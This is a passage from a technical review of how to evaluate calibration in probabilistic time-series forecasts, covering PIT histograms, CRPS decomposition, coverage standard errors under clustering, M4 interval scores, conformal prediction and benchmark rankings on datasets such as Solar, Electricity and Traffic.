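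The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all the intervals together. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to the outcome y, u = F(y). If the forecast for a load is normal with mean 50 kW and standard deviation 10 kW, and the actual load is 60 kW, then u = 0.84. If the forecasts are calibrated, u falls below 0.1 a tenth of the time, below 0.2 a fifth of the time, and so on, so a histogram of u is flat. A U-shaped histogram usually means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump-shaped one that they are too wide, and a sloped one that they are biased.

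A flat histogram guarantees correct coverage only on average over all forecasts. Calibration within a condition requires it separately for each group of cases, such as noon hours or public holidays:

P( y ≤ q(κ) | condition ) = κ for every level κ,

where q(κ) is the predicted quantile. A model can meet this requirement for the whole day taken together and fail it at noon.

Calibration can also be conditioned on the forecast itself. A model is auto-calibrated if, across all the times it issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Auto-calibration implies a flat PIT histogram, but *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows that the reverse does not hold. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes, because a model rarely issues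 exactly the same distribution twice. An auto-calibrated model can still be miscalibrated at particular hours of the day. For example, a forecaster who always issues the distribution of a solar plant's hourly output over the whole year is auto-calibrated, but her forecasts are far too low at noon.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The mean CRPS can be split into three parts, one of which measures calibration. Let S be the mean CRPS of the forecasts and S(cal) their mean CRPS after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that actually went with such forecasts. Let S(ref) be the score of a reference that always gives the overall distribution of the outcomes. Then

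S = [S − S(cal)] − [S(ref) − S(cal)] + S(ref).

The first bracket is reliability, the amount by which recalibration would reduce the score, so lower is better. The second is resolution, the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts improve on the reference, so higher is better. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the outcomes. A poorly calibrated model can therefore have a low CRPS if its resolution is high enough.

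The size of each part except uncertainty depends on the recalibration method. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, applied five methods to the same one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for Frankfurt Airport. The CRPS was 0.75 and the uncertainty 1.21 with all five.

| Method | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Hersbach's, modified: compares frequencies between neighbouring samples | 0.08 | 0.54 |
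| Recalibrates the probability of exceeding each threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Recalibrates each quantile | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Isotonic: recalibrates whole distributions and preserves their order | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Candille and Talagrand's: groups only identical forecasts | 0.75 | 1.21 |

The last method is useless here because no two forecasts are identical. It replaces each forecast with its own outcome, which gets a perfect score, so the entire CRPS counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues recommend the isotonic method, but it has a similar problem if few of the distributions can be ranked from lower to higher. A paper that reports reliability therefore has to name the method it used.

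On Electricity, each client should have its own reference. If one reference pooled all 370 clients, every model would appear to have high resolution just because it predicts higher power use for a factory than for a bakery.

### Intervals that are a fifth too narrow

The penalty for overconfidence can be calculated exactly for normal distributions. Suppose the outcome y is standard normal and the forecast is normal with the correct mean, 0, and standard deviation s. Gneiting and colleagues give a convenient form of the CRPS,

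CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π). The difference X − y has standard deviation √(1 + s²), and X − X′ has standard deviation s√2. Averaging over the outcomes therefore gives

expected CRPS = [ √(2(1 + s²)) − s ] / √π.

| Stated standard deviation s | Expected CRPS | Increase over s = 1 | Coverage of the 90% interval |
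|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 8.1% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 0.579 | 2.6% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.570 | 1.1% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.566 | 0.3% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.564 | – | 90% |
| 1.25 | 0.572 | 1.4% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 0.592 | 5.0% | 99% |

At s = 0.8, outcomes fall outside the 90 per cent interval almost twice as often as they should, yet the score is only 1.1 per cent worse. Near s = 1, the relative increase in the score is about (s − 1)²/4, so a 20 per cent error in the width raises it by about 1 per cent. But the score is proportional to the size of the forecast errors, so errors that are 2 per cent larger raise it by 2 per cent.

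Now compare two models. Model A has errors with a standard deviation of 1 but states 0.8. Model B has errors with a standard deviation of 1.02 and states 1.02, so it is calibrated. Model A wins with 0.570 against 0.575. The pinball losses at single levels explain why:

| Quantile level | Model A, overconfident | Model B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.407 |
| 0.8 | 0.284 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.179 |
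| 0.95 | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Model A is better in the middle of the distribution, where the losses are largest, but worse from the 0.9 quantile upwards. Model B is the better choice for forecasting the 0.99 quantile, where its loss is 12 per cent lower.

With the nine levels that GluonTS uses, the penalty for s = 0.8 is even smaller, at 0.9 per cent. If its errors were normal, a calibrated model that scores 0.0500 on Electricity would score about 0.0505 with all its distributions a fifth too narrow. The DeepAR scores that Omari and colleagues and Kollovieh and colleagues report for that dataset differ by six times as much.

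### Tails that no quantile reaches

The nine levels stop at 0.1 and 0.9, so the benchmark score does not depend on the shape of the distribution beyond them. Here are three forecasts of a client's load, in kilowatts, with the same nine deciles:

| Upper tail | 0.9 quantile | 0.95 quantile | 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62.8 | 66.4 | 73.3 |
| Cut off at the 0.9 quantile | 62.8 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
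| Very long | 62.8 | 80 | 200 |

All three forecasts get the same score whatever the load turns out to be. An electricity company that wants enough capacity for 99 hours out of 100 would provide 63, 73 or 200 kW, depending on the forecast. The benchmark therefore contains no information about 95 or 99 per cent intervals, even for the best-scoring model.

Using more quantile levels would not help much. If the loads follow the normal distribution and a forecast cuts off both tails at the outer deciles, its 98 per cent interval covers only 80 per cent of the loads. But its exact CRPS, which includes every level, is only 0.9 per cent worse than that of the correct forecast. Arnold and colleagues cite other researchers who doubt whether the average CRPS can distinguish forecasts by their tails. Anyone making claims about rare events needs to score the outer quantiles separately.

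### Errors that cancel when pooled

Coverage over a whole dataset can look right because errors in opposite directions cancel. On Solar, the night hours cause this. A forecast of exactly zero has an 80 per cent interval from zero to zero, which always contains the outcome. If 45 per cent of the hours are dark, a perfect model covers 0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 80 = 89 per cent of all outcomes. A model with the nominal 80 per cent coverage over all hours must therefore be overconfident by day:

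| | Night | Daylight | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| Overconfident model | 100% | 64% | 80% |
| Overconfident model, with randomised PIT | 80% | 64% | 71% |

The last row uses a version of the PIT for distributions that give positive probability to single values. In the notation of Resin and colleagues, it is

Z = F(y−) + U × [F(y) − F(y−)],

where F(y−) is the probability of a value strictly below y, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. For a certain zero at night, F(y−) = 0 and F(y) = 1, so Z = U and the night hours produce a flat histogram. Wikipedia pages with few daily views need the same correction. On Solar it removes the excess coverage at night, but the dark hours still dilute the daytime error by almost half. A model with a normal distribution centred on zero at night causes a different distortion. Its PIT is 0.5 in every dark hour, which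 adds a spike to the middle of the histogram and can hide a U-shape from the day.

Pooling forecasts across hours can hide calibration errors even without dark hours. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests models that were trained on large collections of other series and forecast new ones without further training. It measures calibration error as the difference between each of the nine levels and the share of outcomes below the corresponding quantile, averaged over the levels. For the model Moirai-Small on hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, this error is only 0.008 when all 48 forecast steps are pooled. But coverage varies with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 percentage points. When the calibration error is calculated separately for each step, it averages 0.098, twelve times the pooled figure.

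A single correction for all hours can't repair such a model, because it moves coverage in the same direction at every hour. The paper proves that the average separate error can't fall below half its difference from the pooled error, which is about 0.045 here. When the researchers fitted one correction on early windows and tested it on later ones, the average separate error rose from 0.105 to 0.117.

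Errors in high and low forecasts can also cancel when pooled. On the hourly M4 series, the model TabPFN-TS has a pooled error of 0.036. However, 17 per cent of outcomes exceed its predicted 0.9 quantile when that quantile is in its lowest fifth, and 15 per cent fall below its predicted 0.1 quantile when that quantile is in its highest fifth. Both figures would be 10 per cent if the model were calibrated in these groups. M4's series differ greatly in level, so the groups partly reflect differences between series. A table of coverage by series would help show whether the model is wrong about particular series or about particular hours within them.

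### Why calibration alone is not enough

The CRPS is proper, so in the example with normal distributions the expected score is best at s = 1, the true spread. Adler and colleagues suggest that training on a loss of this kind may explain why the pretrained forecasting models they tested are not systematically overconfident, unlike many models for images and text. But when two models are both imperfect, as all models in a benchmark are, the one with the lower CRPS is not necessarily better calibrated.

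Ranking model A above model B on CRPS is also reasonable, because widening model A's distributions by a quarter lowers its score to 0.564, well below model B's 0.575. Model A is the better starting point for anyone who can recalibrate it, but model B is safer for anyone who has to use the outer quantiles as they are.

Ranking models by calibration alone would be worse than ranking them by CRPS, because a useless forecast can be perfectly calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues showed this by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean that changes every time.

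| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: knows the current mean | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological: always gives the long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused: mixes the right distribution with a shifted one | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's: is at random too high, too low or too wide | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

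All four PIT histograms are nearly flat. Hamill's forecaster never issues a correct distribution, but its three kinds of error almost cancel. The CRPS ranks the ideal forecaster first and the climatological forecaster, who ignores current information, last.

This is why Gneiting and colleagues want forecasts to be sharp as well as calibrated. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) supports this for auto-calibrated forecasts, where minimising the loss is the same as maximising sharpness. Mitchell and Wallis do not accept sharpness as a separate criterion, according to *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015). Besher and colleagues compared methods from several families and found that the criteria can favour different models.

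### What to report beside the CRPS

A paper that claims calibrated forecasts on these datasets should add:

- a PIT histogram, in the randomised version for Solar and Wikipedia;
- the coverage and average width of several intervals, such as 50, 80, 90 and 98 per cent, because wide intervals can achieve any coverage;
- the same figures for each hour of the day, for daylight hours only on Solar, and for working days and weekends on Traffic;
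- the pinball loss at each level, including 0.95 and 0.99;
- the reliability part of the CRPS, with the method of recalibration.

The outer intervals require more samples than most papers draw. If 100 samples and the outcome all come from the same distribution, the outcome is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. It therefore falls outside the range of the samples with probability 2/101, or about 2 per cent, so 100 samples are too few for a 99 per cent interval even when the forecast distribution is correct. A 99 per cent interval requires at least 199 samples, and more for a stable estimate of its ends.

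A single figure for calibration error cannot replace the histogram. Adler and colleagues use the same nine-level error and loosely treat values below 0.05 as much better than values above 0.15. The overconfident model A has an error of only 0.036, although its 90 per cent interval covers 81 per cent of outcomes. Their signed measure, the average shortfall in coverage of the 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent intervals, is 0.08 for model A, which does identify it as overconfident. In a ten-bar PIT histogram for model A, the two outer bars would each contain 15 per cent of the outcomes and the two middle bars 8 per cent each.

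## How much can the test windows reveal about calibration?

The test windows can reveal intervals that are far too narrow, but on Solar, Electricity and Traffic they can rarely show whether coverage is wrong by a few percentage points. Although each of these datasets has thousands of scored values, they all come from about seven days, and forecasts for the same day tend to succeed or fail together.

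### 23,016 values or seven days?

Suppose a model's 90 per cent intervals on Solar contain 90 per cent of the 23,016 scored values. If these hits and the remaining misses were all independent, the standard error of the coverage would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 23,016) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Coverage of 89 per cent would then be strong evidence of overconfidence.

But the 137 plants share their weather, so an unexpected bank of cloud causes misses at many of them. Let ρ be the correlation between two hits on the same day, and assume for now that different days are independent. With D days and m values per day, there are n = D × m values. Each hit has variance p(1 − p), where p is the true coverage, and a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 other values from its day. The variance of the observed coverage is therefore

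p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering raises the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent values whose mean would have the same variance.

Solar has m = 137 × 24 = 3,288 values per day. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3,287 × 0.3 = 987. The effective sample size is 23 and the standard error is 6.2 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 80 per cent would be only 1.6 standard errors below 90 per cent.

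Adding more plants would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed D/ρ = 7/0.3 = 23.3, and ten plants would already give 23.1. Leaving out the dark hours also makes almost no difference.

### How strongly do hits cluster?

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Published measurements usually concern forecast errors or the weather itself, and hits are less strongly correlated than errors. If one plant's output is far above the forecast, a neighbour's is probably above it too, but it may still lie inside the interval. For normally distributed errors and correct 90 per cent intervals, the two correlations are related as follows:

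| Correlation of errors within a day | Correlation of hits (ρ) | Effective sample size on Solar | Standard error of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23,016 | 0.2 points |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | about 120 | 2.7 points |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 43 | 4.6 points |
| 0.68 | 0.300 | 23 | 6.2 points |

Hansen's correlations between clear-sky indices in Arizona, 0.87 for nearby sites and 0.39 for distant ones, give a rough idea of the range. If forecast errors had the same correlations, hits in the same hour would have correlations of about 0.54 and 0.10. Hits in different hours would be less correlated, so 0.3 is probably too high as an average over a whole day.

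Misjudged spread can make misses cluster on certain days even if the errors at different plants are unrelated. Suppose a model's intervals have the same widths every day, but its errors are twice as large in showery weather. Its 90 per cent intervals then cover only 59 per cent of outcomes on showery days.

Zheng and Sun plot the errors of one-hour-ahead or one-day-ahead forecasts on the five benchmark datasets from GPVar, a multivariate relative of DeepAR. The errors are correlated over time on all five datasets, and between series on Electricity, Traffic, Wikipedia and M4. Extending the model to learn correlations between the errors of successive steps improved CRPS-Sum, the score for the total of all series, by an average of 14 per cent for GPVar and 7 per cent for a Transformer over nine datasets. But the plots cover only a few series at a time, and Zheng and Sun give no average correlation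 that could replace the 0.3.

A paper can avoid guessing ρ by reporting coverage for each test day. Suppose coverage on the seven days is 97, 95, 93, 96, 70, 94 and 85 per cent. The mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 9.7, so the standard error is 9.7/√7 = 3.7 points. With only seven days, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.45 standard errors each way, from 81 to 99 per cent. The same figures imply a ρ of about 0.10.

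Even this assumes that the days are independent, but unsettled weather often lasts longer than a day. If coverage on consecutive days has a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 6.2 to 7.6 points. It is much larger when the windows overlap. Zheng and Sun's seven windows span only 30 hours, and if those hours count as one cluster with ρ = 0.3, the standard error is 16 points.

### Electricity, Traffic and Wikipedia

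The next table applies the formula to the other datasets, treating each calendar day as a cluster. Wikipedia has 150 test days if its five windows lie end to end.

| Dataset | Scored values | Standard error if independent | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 23,016 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Electricity | 62,160 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Traffic | 161,784 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
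| Wikipedia | 300,000 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Traffic has seven times as many scored values as Solar, but its coverage estimate is no more precise for the same ρ. Its ρ may well be lower, because an accident affects the sensors on one stretch of road, while cloud can cover much of Alabama. The clients in Electricity are even more varied, but a hot day raises demand in many shops and offices at once. Results for part of the week are even less certain. With ρ = 0.05, the standard error for Traffic's two weekend days is 4.7 points.

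Wikipedia's test windows can reveal more about calibration because they include more days and its pages cover many unrelated subjects. The main risk is a change that lasts for weeks. If a model forecasts too little traffic to the whole site, it will make similar errors on many pages throughout a 30-day window. Even a correlation of 0.01 among all 60,000 values in a window gives a standard error of 1.3 points.

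### What one test season leaves out

These standard errors describe how coverage would vary between similar weeks. They don't include differences between the test season and the rest of the year. Suppose a model's intervals on Solar cover 90 per cent of outcomes in autumn, winter and spring, but only 75 per cent in summer. Its coverage over the year is 86 per cent, but a test in October would not reveal the summer shortfall, however many plants it included.

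Testing on the 66 days of 2006 that the benchmark leaves unused would lower Solar's standard error from 6.2 to 1.9 points, but the test would still include no summer days. Holidays are harder to test because there are so few. The older Traffic data probably contain none. The newer version's 146 test days include five US federal holidays, so with ρ = 0.05 the standard error of holiday coverage is about 3 points.

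Regime changes, such as the closure of a major road or a factory's move to night shifts, are rarer still. Thousands of forecasts made after one such change are evidence about that change only. To show that prediction intervals stay reliable after regime changes in general, a test must include many such changes.

Newer benchmarks use more windows. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 20 for datasets with fewer than 10 series and up to 10 for those with 10 to 2,000. It also uses longer horizons, such as 168 hours for energy demand. Ten windows of that length would cover 70 days and reduce the standard error on a dataset like Solar to about 2 points. The confidence intervals in *fev-bench* reflect a different kind of uncertainty, however. Shchur and colleagues resample whole forecasting tasks, not days or series, to estimate how much a comparison of two models depends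 on the choice of tasks.

### M4's intervals for 100,000 series

The M4 competition tested prediction intervals on far more series. Its organisers invited 95 per cent intervals for all 100,000 series and, according to the University of Nicosia, judged them by the mean scaled interval score (MSIS). For an interval from L to U and an outcome y, the unscaled score is

- U − L if y is inside the interval;
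- U − L + 40 × (L − y) if y is below it;
- U − L + 40 × (y − U) if y is above it.

The MSIS averages this over the horizon and divides by the average absolute difference between training values one season apart, which for hourly data means the same hour on consecutive days. A lower MSIS is better.

Suppose a client's interval is 40 to 60 kW and the load is 63. The score is 20 + 40 × 3 = 140. An interval from 35 to 65 would have scored 30, but it would also score 30 instead of 20 on days when the load stays between 40 and 60. The factor of 40 makes the score suit 95 per cent intervals. Raising the upper limit U by one unit always adds 1 to the score and subtracts 40 whenever the outcome is above U, so it lowers the expected score as long as the probability of such an outcome exceeds 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. The MSIS therefore tests the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, which the nine levels of the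 usual CRPS calculation leave out.

The organisers also reported the absolute difference between a method's coverage and 95 per cent. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) gives the official results. *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later reported results for eight methods on all 100,000 series. The eight do not include Smyl's winning method or the naive forecast, but the results show how well the intervals from common statistical methods and DeepAR cover the actual values.

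Zhu and colleagues give only the size of each gap, not its direction. A gap above 5 points must mean that coverage is too low, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. The overall figure reveals the direction of the smaller gaps. AutoARIMA, for example, has gaps of 22.57 points on yearly series, 8.15 on quarterly, 4.09 on monthly and 2.82 on the rest. Weighted by the number of series, these add up to 9.25, exactly its published overall gap, so all four must be in the same direction. The same check works for the other methods in this table:

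| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly, daily and hourly | All series | MSIS, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 72.4% | 86.9% | 90.9% | 92.2% | 85.8% | 21.7 |
| AutoETS | 84.1% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 18.3 |
| AutoTheta | 69.4% | 79.4% | 87.3% | 89.8% | 81.4% | 22.8 |
| DeepAR | 86.9% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 38.4 |
| LbCNNM with conformal prediction | 76.0% | 79.2% | 85.4% | 75.5% | 81.2% | 21.2 |

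Zhu and colleagues build their own intervals on LbCNNM, a point-forecasting method. All five methods are overconfident at every frequency. The three statistical methods, in the first three rows, do worst on yearly series. Some of these series have only 13 training values, too few to estimate a model's parameters or its error reliably.

Methods with good coverage did not always have a good MSIS. The overall coverage of DeepTCN, a neural network, was within 0.83 percentage points of the 95 per cent target, but its MSIS was 34.0. AutoETS missed the target by 4.35 points but had a better MSIS, 18.3. The intervals that Zhu and colleagues propose did best on both measures, with a gap of 0.18 points and an MSIS of 16.4.

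If the series are independent, the standard error of coverage over all 100,000 is 0.07 points. But series from the same period can share a shock such as a recession, and a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise the standard error to 2.2 points. The large shortfalls on yearly series are clear in both cases, whereas the difference between gaps of 0.83 and 0.18 points is clear only if the series are independent.

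These results also give little information about the hourly series that most probabilistic papers use. Only 414 of the 5,000 series in the table's combined column are hourly, and most are daily. The results don't show whether the intervals for any single series are reliable either, because one series has too few test values. Each yearly series, for example, has only six.

### The lowest CRPS and the missing coverage

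Tomar and colleagues give the most detailed coverage figures for Solar, Electricity and Traffic. They tested 11 neural networks, each with five ways of producing a predictive distribution, on seven test windows per dataset. One of the five, engression, produces sample paths by running the network repeatedly (100 times in this study) with random noise added to its input. Training minimises the energy score, which rises with the paths' distance from the outcome and falls with their distance from one another.

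On each dataset, an engression model has the lowest CRPS. The next table shows the coverage of that model's network with each of the five methods, against a stated target of 95 per cent.

| Method | Solar (N-HiTS) | Electricity (BlockLSTM) | Traffic (TSMixer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 98.5% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| Quantile regression | 84.9% | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Conformal prediction | 81.3% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
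| Conformalised quantile regression | 83.6% | 81.5% | 82.4% |
| Engression | 69.1% | 69.7% | 77.1% |

Tomar and colleagues' coverage figures do not support their claim that engression achieves an optimal balance between calibration and sharpness. Only two of the 33 engression models cover at least 90 per cent of outcomes, compared with 21 of the 33 that use a normal distribution. On Solar, engression has a lower CRPS than the normal distribution (0.290 compared with 0.366), but its intervals miss almost a third of the outcomes.

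The results in the middle three rows are probably better than they look. For quantile regression, Tomar and colleagues estimate quantiles only from 0.1 to 0.9, and the interval between those levels should cover 80 per cent of outcomes. The observed coverage is close to 80 per cent for quantile regression, and so are most of the figures for the two conformal methods. These methods may therefore have produced fairly accurate 80 per cent intervals that the paper compares with the wrong target.

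Whether engression's shortfall on Solar is more than chance also depends on the target coverage. With ρ = 0.3, a coverage of 69.1 per cent is almost six standard errors below a target of 95 per cent, but only 1.3 standard errors below a target of 80. Tomar and colleagues report 69.1 ± 1.0, but the ± 1.0 reflects only variation across ten random seeds. It doesn't account for the small number of days or the weather the plants share.

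Zhu and colleagues also measured 95 per cent intervals on the versions of Electricity with 321 clients and Traffic with 862 sensors. They trained on the first 720 hours and tested on the next 96, or four days. If the Electricity file starts on 1 January 2012, those days run from Tuesday to Friday. Six methods had coverage gaps of 0.5 to 4.8 points on the two datasets. With ρ = 0.05, the standard error is 2.4 points, so all twelve gaps are within two standard errors of zero and the test can't show which method is best calibrated.

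### Do conformal intervals solve the problem?

Conformal prediction sets aside part of the data as a calibration set, measures the model's errors there and uses them to set the width of future intervals. If 95 per cent of those errors are below 8 kW, the 95 per cent interval is the forecast plus or minus 8 kW. With a small correction for the size of the calibration set, this guarantees at least the stated coverage on average, for any model, provided that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order.

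Errors in time series usually aren't exchangeable. Besher and colleagues point out that dependence and change over time can make past errors unrepresentative of future ones, which can make coverage too low or too high. In their test on daily COVID-19 cases in Belgium, the intervals from two conformal methods covered every outcome, but their interval scores were about six times those of the pretrained model Chronos-2, whose intervals covered 98 per cent of outcomes.

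On M4, LbCNNM with conformal prediction had the opposite problem, as its 95 per cent intervals covered only 81.2 per cent of outcomes. One likely cause is a small calibration set. Zhu and colleagues calibrate their own method on one horizon of past data, which is six values for a yearly series. If the conformal version does the same, even an interval as wide as the largest of the six errors would cover a new outcome with probability 6/7, or about 86 per cent, assuming the new error is exchangeable with those six. Guaranteeing 95 per cent coverage requires at least 19 errors.

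Conformal prediction moves the problem of too few days from the test set to the calibration set, and having many series doesn't solve it when their errors are correlated. Seven calibration days on Solar supply 23,016 errors, but with ρ = 0.3 they determine coverage only about as precisely as 23 independent errors would. A 90 per cent interval calibrated on them could easily have a true coverage of 84 or 96 per cent.

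### How well calibrated are pretrained models?

Adler and colleagues (2025) compared five pretrained models, which forecast new series without further training, with two baselines and found that the pretrained models were consistently better calibrated. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six such models on energy, traffic and financial data. Models based on xLSTM, a recurrent architecture, stayed well calibrated at all horizons. Transformers that process a series in short blocks of values, called patches, were competitive in accuracy but had calibration problems at long horizons.

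Besher and colleagues tested three pretrained models on Traffic, alongside ten others, with 95 per cent intervals:

| Model | Type | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 99.4% | 0.232 |
| PatchTSTFM | Pretrained | 98.1% | 0.243 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 92.3% | 0.132 |
| DeepAR | Trained on Traffic | 97.5% | 0.196 |
| LSTM with engression | Trained on Traffic | 94.8% | 0.131 |
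| LSTM with quantile regression | Trained on Traffic | 92.8% | 0.097 |
| Transformer-MAF | Trained on Traffic | 80.0% | 0.347 |

The test covers 963 sensors but only one 24-hour window. With ρ = 0.05, the standard error for a single day is 4.9 points, so only Transformer-MAF is clearly different from 95 per cent. Besher and colleagues also compare the models' CRPS ranks with a significance test that treats the sensors as exchangeable. They acknowledge that the test does not adjust for dependence between sensors, and describe their results as illustrative. With many sensors, a difference can look significant in such a test even if it would disappear the next day.

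Too few test days also make calibrated models look miscalibrated. Adler and colleagues measure calibration error over nine quantile levels, and chance gaps between those levels and the observed shares push this error above zero even for a perfect model. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the expected error is about 0.34 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. For Solar, with an effective sample size of 23, that is 0.07, which is above the 0.05 that Adler and colleagues loosely treat as the limit for good calibration. For a single test day with ρ = 0.3, it is 0.18, above the 0.15 that they associate with poor calibration.

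*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* is right that pooling results can hide real errors, but splitting them by hour also increases the calibration error due to chance, because each group contains fewer values. Researchers can estimate this chance error by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose hits cluster as strongly as those in the data, then calculating its calibration error for the same groups and treating only error above that level as evidence against the model being tested.

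## Do rankings on these datasets hold up, and can they still test pretrained models?

Model rankings based on a few datasets often change when researchers use other datasets or give all the models the same inputs. Testing pretrained models raises a further problem, because they may have been trained on the test data.

### Choosing the datasets can choose the winner

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much choosing favourable datasets can improve a model's ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six neural, on 13 datasets and ranked them by a percentage error of their point forecasts. For each method, they searched for the small group of datasets on which it ranked highest.

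| Datasets chosen | Methods that can come first | Methods that can reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | About 40% fewer than with 3 | 77% (10 of 13) |

Papers that introduce a new model typically use three to six datasets, which makes it easy to choose ones that favor the model, intentionally or not.

There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and each method gets credit for its best selection. Even if all 13 methods were equally good, most of them would come first on some selection. The percentages therefore do not mean that a paper with four datasets names the wrong winner 46 per cent of the time.

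The spread of ranks is more informative. The neural network NHITS and the classical method ETS had the best median ranks, but NHITS fell as low as tenth on some datasets. ETS was steadier, except on one dataset where it came twelfth. Two other networks, TCN and Informer, ranged from first to last.

DeepAR performed worst in this study but ranked well ahead of ETS in the comparison by Borchert and colleagues, which used normalised CRPS on 44 datasets. The two studies used different datasets, scores and settings, so it is unclear which of these differences reversed the order.

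The study by Roque and colleagues has little overlap with these five datasets. Its Traffic and Wikipedia data are daily, with about 200 series each, and its M4 data are monthly, quarterly and yearly. But the same exercise is possible with the CRPS values that Kollovieh and colleagues published in 2023, which cover eight models on all five datasets. Of the ten possible selections of three datasets, TSDiff-Cond has the best average rank in seven and TSDiff-Q in the other three, so the selection only decides between two versions of the same method. Choosing a single dataset can change the result more, because the Transformer has the best score on Wikipedia. The ranking is fairly stable, but it comes from the group that developed TSDiff and doesn't show whether another group would get the same scores.

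### Differences that have nothing to do with the architecture

Two other studies examine why published rankings contradict each other. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports results from more than 3,500 networks trained on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the experimental set-up or the error measure undermined the belief that newly published models advance the state of the art. The paper proposes standard evaluation with reproducible settings and statistical tests.

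Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*. A new model usually differs from its competitors in several ways at once, and researchers credit the gain to the part they highlight, such as a new kind of attention. The gain may actually come from a choice that appears only in the code.

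One such choice is whether a model has some parameters specific to each series. A hybrid model shares most parameters across all series, as a global model does, but adds a few for each series to learn its particular patterns. DeepAR, the standard example of a global model, is a hybrid in this sense, because in the original paper it receives a code that identifies the series.

Moretti and colleagues trained four architectures in both forms on the long-horizon versions of Electricity, Traffic and Solar, using 96 steps of context to forecast the next 96. The figures are mean squared errors on rescaled data, averaged over three runs.

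| Model | Electricity, hybrid | Electricity, global | Traffic, hybrid | Traffic, global | Solar, hybrid | Solar, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.136 | 0.151 | 0.417 | 0.392 | 0.196 | 0.205 |
| Crossformer | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.540 | 0.512 | 0.177 | 0.166 |
| TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.180 | 0.464 | 0.463 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| iTransformer | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.435 | 0.409 | 0.189 | 0.197 |

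Crossformer and TimeMixer are hybrid in their published form, and iTransformer is global. On Electricity, iTransformer clearly outperforms TimeMixer when both are hybrid and when both are global. TimeMixer scores slightly better in the published forms (0.151 against 0.154) only because its hybrid form has extra parameters.

The extra parameters improve all four models on Electricity but raise their error on Traffic, though TimeMixer's rises by only 0.001. Moretti and colleagues expect the effect to depend on how similar the series are. These results fit that expectation, since the road sensors all measure the same thing, while the electricity clients range from schools to factories.

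Moretti and colleagues summarise three further experiments in the slides for their 2026 conference presentation of the paper. Adding or removing extra inputs, such as calendar features, changed performance substantially. Simple networks matched or beat complex ones once properly configured. When an ordinary network layer replaced the component that is supposed to link the series, performance stayed the same or improved. The researchers propose that every paper include a standard card listing such choices. Context length should be on the card too, since it can also reverse a ranking.

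### Do these findings carry over to CRPS?

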